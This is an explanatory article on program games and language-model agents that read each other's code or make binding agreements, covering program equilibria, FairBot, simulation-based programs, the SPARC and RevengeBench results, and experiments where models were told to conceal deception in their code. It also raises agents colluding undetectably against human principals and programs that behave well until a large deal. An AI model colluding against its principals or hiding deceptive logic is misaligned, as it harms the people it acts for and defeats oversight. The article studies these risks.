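# Experiments on language-model agents that read each other's code or make binding agreements

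## Why visible code or a binding agreement can change what self-interested agents do

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) set up to act in an environment, usually with a goal written into its prompt. As such agents begin to trade and negotiate, they face an old question from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The question is whether two parties with different goals can trust each other enough to make a deal. Since 2025 researchers have tested two arrangements that might create this trust. In one, each agent can read the program or written strategy that decides the other's behaviour. In the other, the agents enter an agreement whose terms the environment carries out. Whether these arrangements work matters to an agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, because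 a principal loses out whenever two agents pass up a bargain that would have benefited both sides. It also matters for safety, because agents could use the same trust against people. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that agents that can fully see each other's workings could collude against their human principals in ways that people can neither match nor detect. Misaligned AI systems, those with goals their developers did not intend, would also need this kind of trust to make deals against people.

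Training every agent to be generous would not solve the problem, because an agent also has to protect the interests of the person it represents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account should not give money away without permission, and that an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference when a better deal is possible. Cooperation therefore has to be worthwhile for each side separately.

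### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The traditional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
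|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two players who consider only their own payoffs will both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

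Other studies use different payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, sets the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 4 and keeps the others at 3, 1 and 0. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he explains that version as a choice between adding 1 to your own payoff and adding 3 to the other player's. In Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 2 from its opponent's. All three versions rank the four outcomes the same way, so the argument for defecting is the same, though exact thresholds depend on the numbers.

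Talking beforehand does not help, because A still gets a higher payoff from defecting, whatever it has promised. Game theorists call announcements and promises that nothing enforces cheap talk. Repeating the game does help, because defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) reviews the general result that patient players who repeat a game can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. But two strangers' agents may deal with each other only once. In that case, either each agent has to see the rule by which the other will choose, or something outside both of them has to enforce their promises.

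### Games between programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which players can see each other's decision rules because the rules are computer programs. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In a program game, often called an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. The players then receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by replacing its own while the others stay fixed.

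The rules guarantee that the program a player shows is the program that runs and that every program eventually returns a move, neither of which is certain in a real deal. (Tennenholtz's own programming language has no loops, so his programs always finish.) The rules also assume that both sides are willing to show their code. Oesterheld notes in the interview that algorithms already make the decisions on both sides of many stock trades, but that trading is usually close to zero-sum, so firms don't want to show competitors how their bots work. Mutual transparency, the degree to which agents can see the program, strategy or policy behind each other's behaviour, is attractive when there is something to gain jointly. Until recently, games with visible code were studied mainly in theory, but experiments are now possible because language models can write and read the programs.

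### A program that cooperates only with its own copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If player B switches to any other program, the texts differ and player A's program defects. B then earns 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. Two economists, McAfee and Howard, had each found this program in the 1980s.

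The same device can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for any payoffs the players can reach with their strategies, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that minimum is 1. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, so the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. This is an equilibrium because if the first player switched to another program, the second would always defect, leaving the first with at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Visible code therefore makes good bargains possible but doesn't determine which bargain the players reach, or whether they reach one.

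Exact copying is also brittle. The match fails if one program has an extra space, a comment, or its two clauses in a different order. Critch notes that if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python, their programs defect against each other. In practice the two programmers have to agree on a common text in advance, which is plausible for two copies of one company's software but much less so for programs that different people wrote at different times. A looser test that searches for friendly-looking passages is worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entrants checked the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

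### A program that looks for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can encode statements about a program's output.

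Exploiting FairBot is impossible as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If an opponent is going to defect, no proof that it cooperates exists, so FairBot defects too and the opponent gets 1. What happens when FairBot meets FairBot is much less obvious. Each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, and it looks as if both searches must run on without result and end in defection. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face this question without a hint got it wrong at first, himself included. In fact the two cooperate, by way of Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness results. The theorem concerns a formal system such as Peano arithmetic and any statement P. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P outright. The argument then runs:

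1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and will cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code alone, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

Nothing in this depends on the two texts being alike. Two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages.

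FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's version searches only proofs shorter than a fixed number of characters, and he proved that the programs still cooperate if that limit is large enough. With a smaller limit, the search fails and both programs defect. Levine lists the limit needed for a particular proof system as an open problem.

The move a program makes when it finds no proof matters a great deal. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove the opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters (about 200 thousand pages, by the paper's estimate), it finds the proof and defects. Two copies of this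 program also defect against each other if they have enough room to search, even though each cooperates by default, because the four steps above work just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Filan, in conversation with Oesterheld, compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, in that a program that meets its own copy brings about whichever move it tries to prove, and so its author has to choose cooperation.

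FairBot has two further weaknesses. First, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, such as a language model. Second, FairBot cooperates with programs that would have cooperated regardless, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. Their remedy, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Oesterheld is less sure that it is wise to take advantage of an unconditional cooperator. An opponent might have picked its program at random from a set that includes the unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Defecting to get 5 from the first program would then lose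 the cooperation of the second.

### A program that simulates the other

Running the other program is simpler than proving theorems about it. But if each program just runs the other and copies the result, neither finishes, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program cooperate with some small probability e without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent's input, and copies the answer.

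When two such programs meet, each run in the chain of simulations has a chance e of stopping and cooperating. The chain ends after about 1/e runs on average, and each program above the last one copies its cooperation, so both players earn 3. A player that instead submits a program that always defects gets 5 with probability e, when the simulating program cooperates without running a simulation, and 1 otherwise. The average payoff is 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e, which is below 3 whenever e is below one half.

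That calculation covers only a deviator that always defects. A deviator could instead cooperate with probability q each time its program runs. Its real move and its move in the other player's simulation are then drawn independently, so it sometimes cooperates in the simulation but defects in the real game and collects 5. Its average payoff is 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q². This equals 3 at q = 1, which is full cooperation, and rises as q falls slightly below 1 if e is greater than one third. With e at 0.4, a deviator that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02, while one that always defects earns only 2.6. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium only for e up to one third. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, random play brings no such advantage, and his limit is two thirds. In either case a small e preserves the equilibrium but requires more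 computing time, with a match taking about a hundred runs at e = 0.01.

The program works against rewritten opponents and neural networks because it only needs to be able to run its opponent. It fails with more than two players. If each program has to simulate two others with probability 1 − e, every run starts 2 − 2e new ones on average, so for e below one half the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. The program also relies on the opponent being unable to tell whether it is being simulated. This is always true in the formal game, where the simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, but it may not be true in the world. An agent that could tell would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match and get the payoff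 of 5. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, even though they work on quite different principles and their programmers need not have agreed on anything. The exact-copy program defects against both.

### Agreements that something enforces

In a binding agreement, the environment or a third party carries out the terms regardless of what the parties later prefer. One common kind is the side-payment contract, which transfers payoff between players depending on their actions. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves by a published rule for players who delegate to it.

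Binding agreements resemble program games. A clause such as "we pay if you deliver" is a conditional rule that the other side can read before acting, and Critch and colleagues note that earlier economists used almost the same mathematics to describe legal contracts and price competition between firms. Players in a program game must trust that the code they are shown is the code that runs, while parties to a contract must trust the enforcer to notice what happened and apply the terms. Neither party to a contract has to understand how the other makes its decisions.

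### Which types spread

In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own program, but this does not determine which of several programs, or several language models, would become common if people kept dropping those with low payoffs. To work that out, experimenters use replicator dynamics, a calculation in which types that score above the population average grow in share and those below it shrink. They first build a payoff table by playing every type against itself and against the others. (When the types are language models, matches between copies of one model are called self-play, and matches between different models are called cross-play.) They then choose starting shares and calculate each type's average payoff against a random member of the population. Each type's next share is its current share times its average payoff, divided by the population's average payoff.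 The calculation then repeats with the new shares.

In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of agent, one always defects and the other plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat agents each earn 3 in every round. When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, it earns 0 in the first round while the defector earns 5, and both earn 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds.

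| Total over ten rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection earns** | 14 | 10 |

If tit-for-tat makes up a share x of the population, it averages 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x, and constant defection averages 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat does better when 17x > 1, which means its share must exceed 1/17, or about 6%. Its share shrinks from a start of 5%, but at 10% it averages 11.1 against the defectors' 10.4, so its share rises to 10.6% in one step and keeps growing until it has nearly the whole population.

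Dividing those four totals by ten gives 3, 0.9, 1.4 and 1, exactly the average payoffs in single-round games among simulating programs with e = 0.1 and pure defectors. The threshold is therefore again 1/17. Oesterheld describes his program as a counterpart of tit-for-tat for one-shot games. In this example, a chain of simulations averaging ten runs has the same effect on payoffs as ten real rounds.

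The calculation covers only the strategies in its table. Adding a strategy that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth would change the forecast, because it earns 32 against tit-for-tat, more than tit-for-tat earns against itself. The exact-copy program's success also depends on the mix. The program earns 3 against a copy and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 1 against either, so the program spreads among defectors from any starting share. But if a population contains two versions of it that differ only by a stray space, each treats the other as a defector, and whichever version starts out more common drives out the other.

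## Predicting what another agent's program will do

FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent, and Oesterheld's program simulates its opponent. A language-model agent that receives another agent's code usually reads it and predicts what it will do, which is less exact. Above all, the agent has to predict whether the other program cooperates only with those who cooperate in return or exploits them. A conditional cooperator and an exploiter may both open with a friendly move and contain reassuring comments, so the agent has to tell them apart by their logic.

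Letting agent A read player B's program gives B a reason to cooperate only if A reads it accurately enough. Suppose A cooperates if it takes the program for a conditional cooperator, defects if it takes it for a defector, and judges either kind correctly with probability a. Suppose also that B's conditional cooperator always makes the same move as A. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditional cooperator earns 3 when A reads it correctly and 1 when A does not, so it averages 1 + 2a. A program that always defects earns 1 when A reads it correctly and 5 when A does not, so it averages 5 − 4a. B does better with the conditional cooperator only if a is above two thirds. At 60% accuracy, the conditional cooperator averages 2.2 and the defector 2.6. At 90%, the conditional cooperator averages 2.8 and the defector 1.4.

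### The SPARC test

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation) to test this kind of reading. It contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from the open-source Python library Axelrod. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, with an average of 76. Of these, 85 make some of their choices at random, and the other 154 are deterministic.

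The model reads each program's source code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The experimenters find the right answer by running the program. A single defection makes the answer "no", so the test also catches programs that cooperate at first and defect later.

Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's first tournament, is short enough to trace by hand. In the Axelrod documentation its code consists of two tests and a default:

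1. If the program has not yet made a move, it cooperates.
2. If the opponent's last move was to defect, it defects.
3. Otherwise it cooperates.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, the program's first test makes it cooperate in round 1. In rounds 2 to 10, neither test applies, because the program has already made a move and the opponent's last move was to cooperate. The program therefore follows its default, which is also to cooperate, so the right answer is "yes". Other programs in the collection take much more work to predict, because they may look many rounds back or inherit part of their behaviour from other code.

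A model could also get the answer without following the logic at all. The Axelrod documentation for a strategy named Davis, for instance, opens with a description in plain English that says the player starts by cooperating for ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore tested three versions of every program. The original version keeps its names and comments. For the masked version they removed the comments and descriptions and replaced the name of each strategy with a meaningless label. For the obfuscated version they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings, which leaves the logic intact but gives the reader almost no words to go on. (In about 2% of programs, a trace of the strategy's name survived.)

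They also varied the prompt. In the zero-shot condition, the model had to answer "yes" or "no" at once. In the chain-of-thought condition, it first reasoned through the program step by step, and a second prompt then asked for the one-word answer. Two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, so they received only the zero-shot prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, with zero-shot scores in the first three columns of numbers and chain-of-thought scores in the last three.

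| Model | Original, zero-shot | Masked, zero-shot | Obfuscated, zero-shot | Original, with reasoning | Masked, with reasoning | Obfuscated, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
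| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 58.1 | 43.6 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Chain of thought made the largest difference. It raised Mistral Small's score on the original programs from 40.2% to 79.7% and helped every model tested both with and without it. This is to be expected, because the task requires following a program through ten rounds, and a model that must answer immediately cannot write down the intermediate steps.

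Removing the names mattered less. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found no significant effect of masking and described the effect of obfuscation as minor. That description fits the best models, since o4-mini lost about three points and DeepSeek-R1 lost none, but some weaker models lost much more. GPT-4.1 Nano with chain of thought fell from 82.2% to 68.9%, and Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B), answering directly, fell from 68.5% to 49.8%. These models apparently relied partly on the words in the code.

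Programs that use randomness were harder for the models, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The strongest models still did reasonably well on them. For example, o4-mini's 88% overall accuracy means that it got at least about two thirds of the random programs right. Some of the remaining errors may be due to chance rather than misreading. A program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round will cooperate ten times in a row in about 35% of matches. If the official answer comes from a single run, as the paper's description suggests, a reader who understands this program perfectly will predict that it won't cooperate all ten times, and will be marked wrong about a third of the time.

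### How much an accuracy of 88% shows

In their conference slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner answer "Yes!" when asking whether AIs can reason about strategic code. How well the scores support this depends first on how many of the 239 programs have "yes" as the right answer, which the paper does not report alongside its results. If 80% of the programs had the same right answer, a model that always gave that answer would score 80% without reading the programs.

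The lowest scores offer a clue. Random guessing gets about 50% however the answers divide, and with 239 programs luck moves that by only about three points either way. Mistral Small's 40.2% is too low to be random guessing. A model that knows nothing about the programs can fall that far only by leaning towards one answer when the other is more often right, and even then it should not fall below the share of the rarer answer. That puts the rarer answer at 40% of the programs or less, and the score for always giving the commoner answer at 60% or more. (The inference fails if the model misread programs in a consistent direction, or if the scoring counted badly formatted replies as errors.)

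o4-mini's 88% is a strong result against a baseline of 60%, since it makes 12 errors per hundred programs and a constant answer makes 40. If the true baseline were 75%, o4-mini would still make about half as many errors as a constant answer, but the 75.1% scored by Qwen 2.5 (7B) with chain of thought would be no evidence of understanding. The evidence that models can follow these programs is therefore fairly good for the best models but much weaker for the small ones, which mostly score between 75% and 82% with chain of thought.

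SPARC's question also does not separate conditional cooperators from other programs, because it covers only how a program treats an opponent that never defects. Davis, the strategy described above, cooperates for ten rounds whatever its opponent does, and only then begins to punish an opponent that has defected. The answer is "yes" for Davis, for tit-for-tat and for a program that cooperates unconditionally, so an agent can't use it to find out whether the other side will retaliate. Over ten rounds, a constant defector earns 50 points against Davis but only 14 against tit-for-tat.

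The answer "no" covers an equally mixed set of programs. A program that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth is in the same class as one that always defects, although a tit-for-tat player earns 27 points against the first and 9 against the second.

More importantly for program games, SPARC never tests how a program would treat the reader's own program. Its programs respond to the moves of an opponent that is always the same, whereas in a program game the reader has to work out what the two programs will do together. PrudentBot and Tennenholtz's exact-copy program both defect against a constant cooperator, so the right answer to SPARC's question would be "no" for both, although each cooperates with its own copy. A model could classify both correctly and still not know how to get either to cooperate.

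The 88% accuracy is an average over a library of programs that people wrote for other purposes, but someone who wants to exploit a particular reader would look for a program that it misjudges. In the calculation at the start of this section, a conditional cooperator that A recognizes 88% of the time averages 2.76. A program that always defects but passes for a cooperator with probability m averages 1 + 4m, so an exploiter needs only one program that fools A more than 44% of the time to do better than the cooperator. SPARC contains no programs written to fool the model, so it provides no estimate of how hard such a program would be to find.

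All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what today's much stronger models can do with such programs. However, some of the twelve may have been trained on the library's better-known strategies, which could have raised their scores. Testing stronger models would not remove the limits of the question.

### What an opponent's code is worth to an exploiter

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond yes-or-no answers and measures what an agent gains by acting on what it knows about another program. It uses 75 programs that language models wrote for five competitive games, including poker and BattleSnake, where each program steers a snake around a board. The programs are up to 443 lines long and are often longer than those in SPARC.

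The main task was to reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. In each of five rounds, a coding agent watched the hidden program play 20 opponents. In the full version of the task, it could also write up to five opponents of its own to draw out informative moves. It then submitted a program meant to make the same moves in the same situations. The researchers measured how much of the gap between a simple starter program and the hidden one the submitted program closed. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap, and GPT-oss-120b, the weakest of the twelve models, closed 34%. GPT-5.5 reached 83% at high reasoning effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

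They then tested whether such knowledge helps an agent win. Each of five language models wrote a program to beat a fixed target over five rounds of 30 matches, and could revise it after seeing each round's results. There were 20 targets, five from each of four games, with poker left out. In the blind condition the model knew only the game's rules. In the recovered condition it also received the code reconstructed from behaviour in the earlier task. In the third condition it received the target's true code.

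For all five models, the average win rate was lowest in the blind condition, higher with recovered code and highest with the true code. The gain depended mainly on the model's blind win rate and was larger against targets where that rate was low. The correlation between blind win rate and the gain from true code ranged from −0.41 for GPT-5 to −0.81 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Averaged over the five rounds, GPT-5 did almost equally well in all three conditions because it already won often without any code.

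The average does not show how the advantage changed over time, however. GPT-5 gained a lot from the true code in the first round, but its advantage then shrank towards zero as its blind programs improved with feedback from the matches. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast learned little from feedback, so their advantage lasted. Two agents that deal with each other only once get no such feedback, so the first round is the relevant one for them, and in that round the code was valuable even to a strong model.

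These gains measure exploitation, because in all of these games one side's win is the other's loss, and the target never reads the challenger's program or changes in response to it. The experiment shows that models can use knowledge of a program to gain an advantage over it, which gives an agent a reason to keep its code private unless nobody can exploit it. It does not show whether the same models would use that knowledge to find a cooperative arrangement. The prompt also included instructions to write a robust program first and avoid fragile exploits, so the gains may be smaller than those of an agent that set out to find a single weakness.

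The recovered condition matters for transparency because the target had never disclosed its code. An agent that keeps its program private may still reveal much of it through its behaviour if others can watch it often enough. The experiment probably overstates how well this works, since the researchers used only the five targets in each game whose programs had been reconstructed best in the earlier task, and none of the targets tried to conceal anything. Rahmani and colleagues also point out that different programs can behave almost identically in every situation observed so far. A program that cooperates in a hundred small deals but contains a line that makes it defect in a large one has the record of a reliable partner, and only someone who read the code could find that line before the large deal.

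## The programs language models write when the opponent can read them

A player in a program game must write a program to play against one it has not yet seen. To respond to the opponent's code, the program has to read that code itself during the match. People tried to write such programs before language models could, with poor results.

### Two tournaments between programs that people wrote

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, held a tournament of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each entrant wrote a program in Scheme, a programming language that makes it easy for one program to run the text of another. Every program played every other program once, with the opponent's source code as input and ten seconds to choose a move. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and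 moved at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

Much of this ranking was due to luck. Three entries that always cooperated in the end scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. When one participant reran the tournament 100 times, the average scores of those three entries were within 0.1 points of each other. In the averages, the official winner fell to third place, the runner-up to seventh and the third-placed entry to sixth. Second place went to an entry that, according to another participant, never cooperated. If most programs had been able to recognize conditional cooperators and defect against everyone else, an entry that always defected would have earned little more than the payoff for mutual defection and finished near the bottom.

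The participants' comments suggest several reasons for the failure. Some programs did not work as intended. One entrant's program simulated its opponents but crashed whenever an opponent's code contained Scheme's command for running other code. Simulating an opponent that moved at random also did not reliably predict its real move. Entrants had prepared for clever opponents but mostly met simple ones. One submitted a program that always cooperated, expecting the other programs to reward it, but they didn't. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) looks back on this tournament and concludes that formally verifying a program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice.

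A second tournament in 2014 relied on simulation instead. The game was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and before each move a program could run its opponent on any imagined history of play. Glass explains that the organizer built simulation into the tournament's language as a protected command, because programs that freely simulate each other may never finish. Eleven programs entered, and the organizer ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker programs in stages. In 963 of the runs, the same three programs reached the final stage and cooperated with each other throughout. All three simulated the opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and defected only if it would not.

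This result was much better for cooperation, partly because the game had changed. Over 100 rounds, a program can reciprocate without knowing anything about its opponent's code. The programs also never saw each other's source text, and the organizer accepted a participant's objection that the set-up was not really a program game.

### Learning agents that can predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, replaced hand-written programs with agents that learned from their payoffs. Two agents played a one-shot game repeatedly, and each could predict how the other would move against it. An agent's policy specified how often it predicted the opponent's move before choosing, how it responded to each predicted move, and what it did without a prediction. To avoid an endless regress, each agent had to choose without a prediction at least one time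 in a thousand. Oesterheld's simulating program is one such policy, so the agents could in principle learn it.

After every round, each agent adjusted its policy slightly in the direction that promised a higher payoff. A simple learner calculates this direction as if its opponent's policy will stay the same. An opponent-aware learner accounts for the opponent's learning and also favours changes that will push the opponent's next adjustment in a helpful direction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two simple learners always ended in mutual defection, even though each could predict the other. Two opponent-aware learners reliably ended in mutual cooperation, with policies similar to Oesterheld's program.

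Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this study as evidence that transparent learning agents do not converge on cooperation. That is true of the simple learners, but Hutter found that opponent-aware learners did converge on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent-aware learners had trouble in chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each driver would rather go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. Each agent tried to manoeuvre the other into swerving, and both could end up going straight.

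Hutter also asks which learning method a principal would choose for its agent. In a simple game where each player gains by pushing its own number up at the other's expense, he compared a more aggressive opponent-aware method with a more restrained one. Both principals do better if both choose the restrained method than if both choose the aggressive one, but each does better with the aggressive method whatever the other chooses, so the choice of agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Whether transparency leads to cooperation therefore depends partly on how the agents adapt to each other. Language models can adapt by reading the opponent's last program and writing a new one.

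### How the language-model matches worked

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner set copies of one model against each other. The model was Kimi-K2, an open-weight model that did well on their SPARC test of code reading. Each match had ten meta-rounds, and each meta-round went as follows:

1. The experimenters give each model the rules, a goal, the full history of earlier meta-rounds, and the program that its opponent submitted in the previous one.
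2. The model analyses that program and writes a plan in ordinary language, which the opponent never sees.
3. In response to another prompt, the model turns its plan into a Python function.
4. The two functions play the game. At every move, each function receives the moves so far, its own source code and the opponent's current source code.
5. The results go into the history, and the next meta-round begins.

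An agent can therefore use its opponent's code at two points. Between meta-rounds, the model can read the program the opponent has just used. During play, the function can read the program the opponent is currently using. Only the reading during play makes this a program game in Tennenholtz's sense, since the model reads each program only after the match against it is over. The function, however, must read the code with ordinary programming tools, such as searching the text for patterns or parsing its syntax.

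One of the two games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten rounds per meta-round and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, played on a small grid whose edges wrap around. A red player and a blue player move at the same time, and the grid always holds one red coin and one blue coin. When a player collects a coin, a new one of the same colour appears at a random place.

| Coin collected | Collector's score | Other player's score |
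|---|---|---|
| **Collector's own colour** | +1 | 0 |
| **Other player's colour** | +1 | −2 |

In the Coin Game, taking whichever coin is nearer brings in points faster, so each player is tempted to ignore colour. If each player collects ten coins of its own colour, both score 10, but if half of each player's ten coins are the other's colour, each gains 10, loses 10 and finishes with zero. The conflict is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a program must also navigate the grid, and there is no single "defect" move.

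The experimenters gave each agent one of three goals. Payoff maximizers had to maximize their score and defend it against attempts to reduce it. Cooperative agents had to maximize their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent when this raised their score. The experimenters reminded them in the prompt that the opponent would later read their code, and told them to describe any deception in the plan but conceal it in the program.

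The three types make six pairings, counting each type against itself. Each pairing played ten matches of every game, so each game produced 60 matches and 1,200 programs.

### Scores and strategies

Payoff-maximizing, deceptive and cooperative agents all generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. Payoff maximizers did best in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing. Payoff maximizers and deceptive agents both took some advantage of cooperative agents and lowered their scores, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the damage as moderate. The agents instructed to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game.

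The result is some evidence that a cooperative agent can survive among exploiters when it can read their last program. It is weaker evidence that deception fails in general, because the deceiver and its target were always the same model, so neither had an advantage in writing misleading code or seeing through it. A stronger model might mislead a weaker one much more often.

To find out what the agents were doing, the experimenters used GPT-4o as a judge model. For every meta-round after the first, the judge received an agent's plan and program, along with the plan and program that its opponent had used one meta-round earlier. It then decided whether each of five descriptions applied:

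| Label | What the new program does |
|---|---|
| Independent development | Shows no reaction to the opponent's last program |
| Countermeasure | Defends against the opponent's last program |
| Exploitation attempt | Uses an apparent weakness in that program |
| Direct imitation | Copies that program's main logic |
| Feint | Serves mainly to mislead the opponent |

Cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures, did most of the imitating, and rarely attempted exploitation or feints. Deceptive agents made the most exploitation attempts and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Payoff maximizers mixed countermeasures with exploitation. A few sentences in the prompt were enough to produce these differences, which were similar in both games.

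These labels describe intentions better than effects. The judge read the agents' private plans, where deceptive agents had been told to describe their deceptions, so it could label a program a feint even if the code would not have fooled anyone. The scores are the only evidence of effects, and deception improved them little.

From the second meta-round onwards, the judge classed 9.9% of strategies as independent development and found some reaction to the opponent's last program in the rest. This is not very surprising, since the prompt told the model to analyse that program first and base its strategy on the analysis. It does show that Kimi-K2 followed the instruction and that its programs changed in response to what it read.

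### The programs stop reading the opponent's code

The judge's labels do not distinguish between a model that reads the opponent's old program and a function that reads the current one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the function's reading separately with their Opponent Script Access Score. They parse each function, mark the input that contains the opponent's code, and follow that input through the function's variables, calls and conditions. For example, a function might copy the opponent's code into a variable, count how often the word "defect" occurs in it, and defect if the count is above three. The mark passes from the input to the variable, then to the count and the decision, so the function scores high. A function that plays tit-for-tat from the record of moves never uses the marked input and scores low.

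In both games, the score was highest in the first meta-round and then fell sharply, even though the prompts kept reminding the model that its function could analyse the opponent's current code. A likely explanation is that the opponent has no earlier program in the first meta-round, so the model can only write a function that will do the reading. From the second meta-round onwards, the model can read the opponent's last program itself and write a function suited to it. A language model also reads code far better than a function that searches for words, which is easy to fool.

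The language model understands code better than the function it writes, but it sees only a program that the opponent may already have replaced. The function receives the opponent's current program but has only crude tools for analyzing it. Glass suggests that a practical entrant today would have its program send the opponent's source to an AI agent and act on the agent's summary. He cites Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner as a study of this design, but in their matches the language model had finished its work before the two functions played each other.

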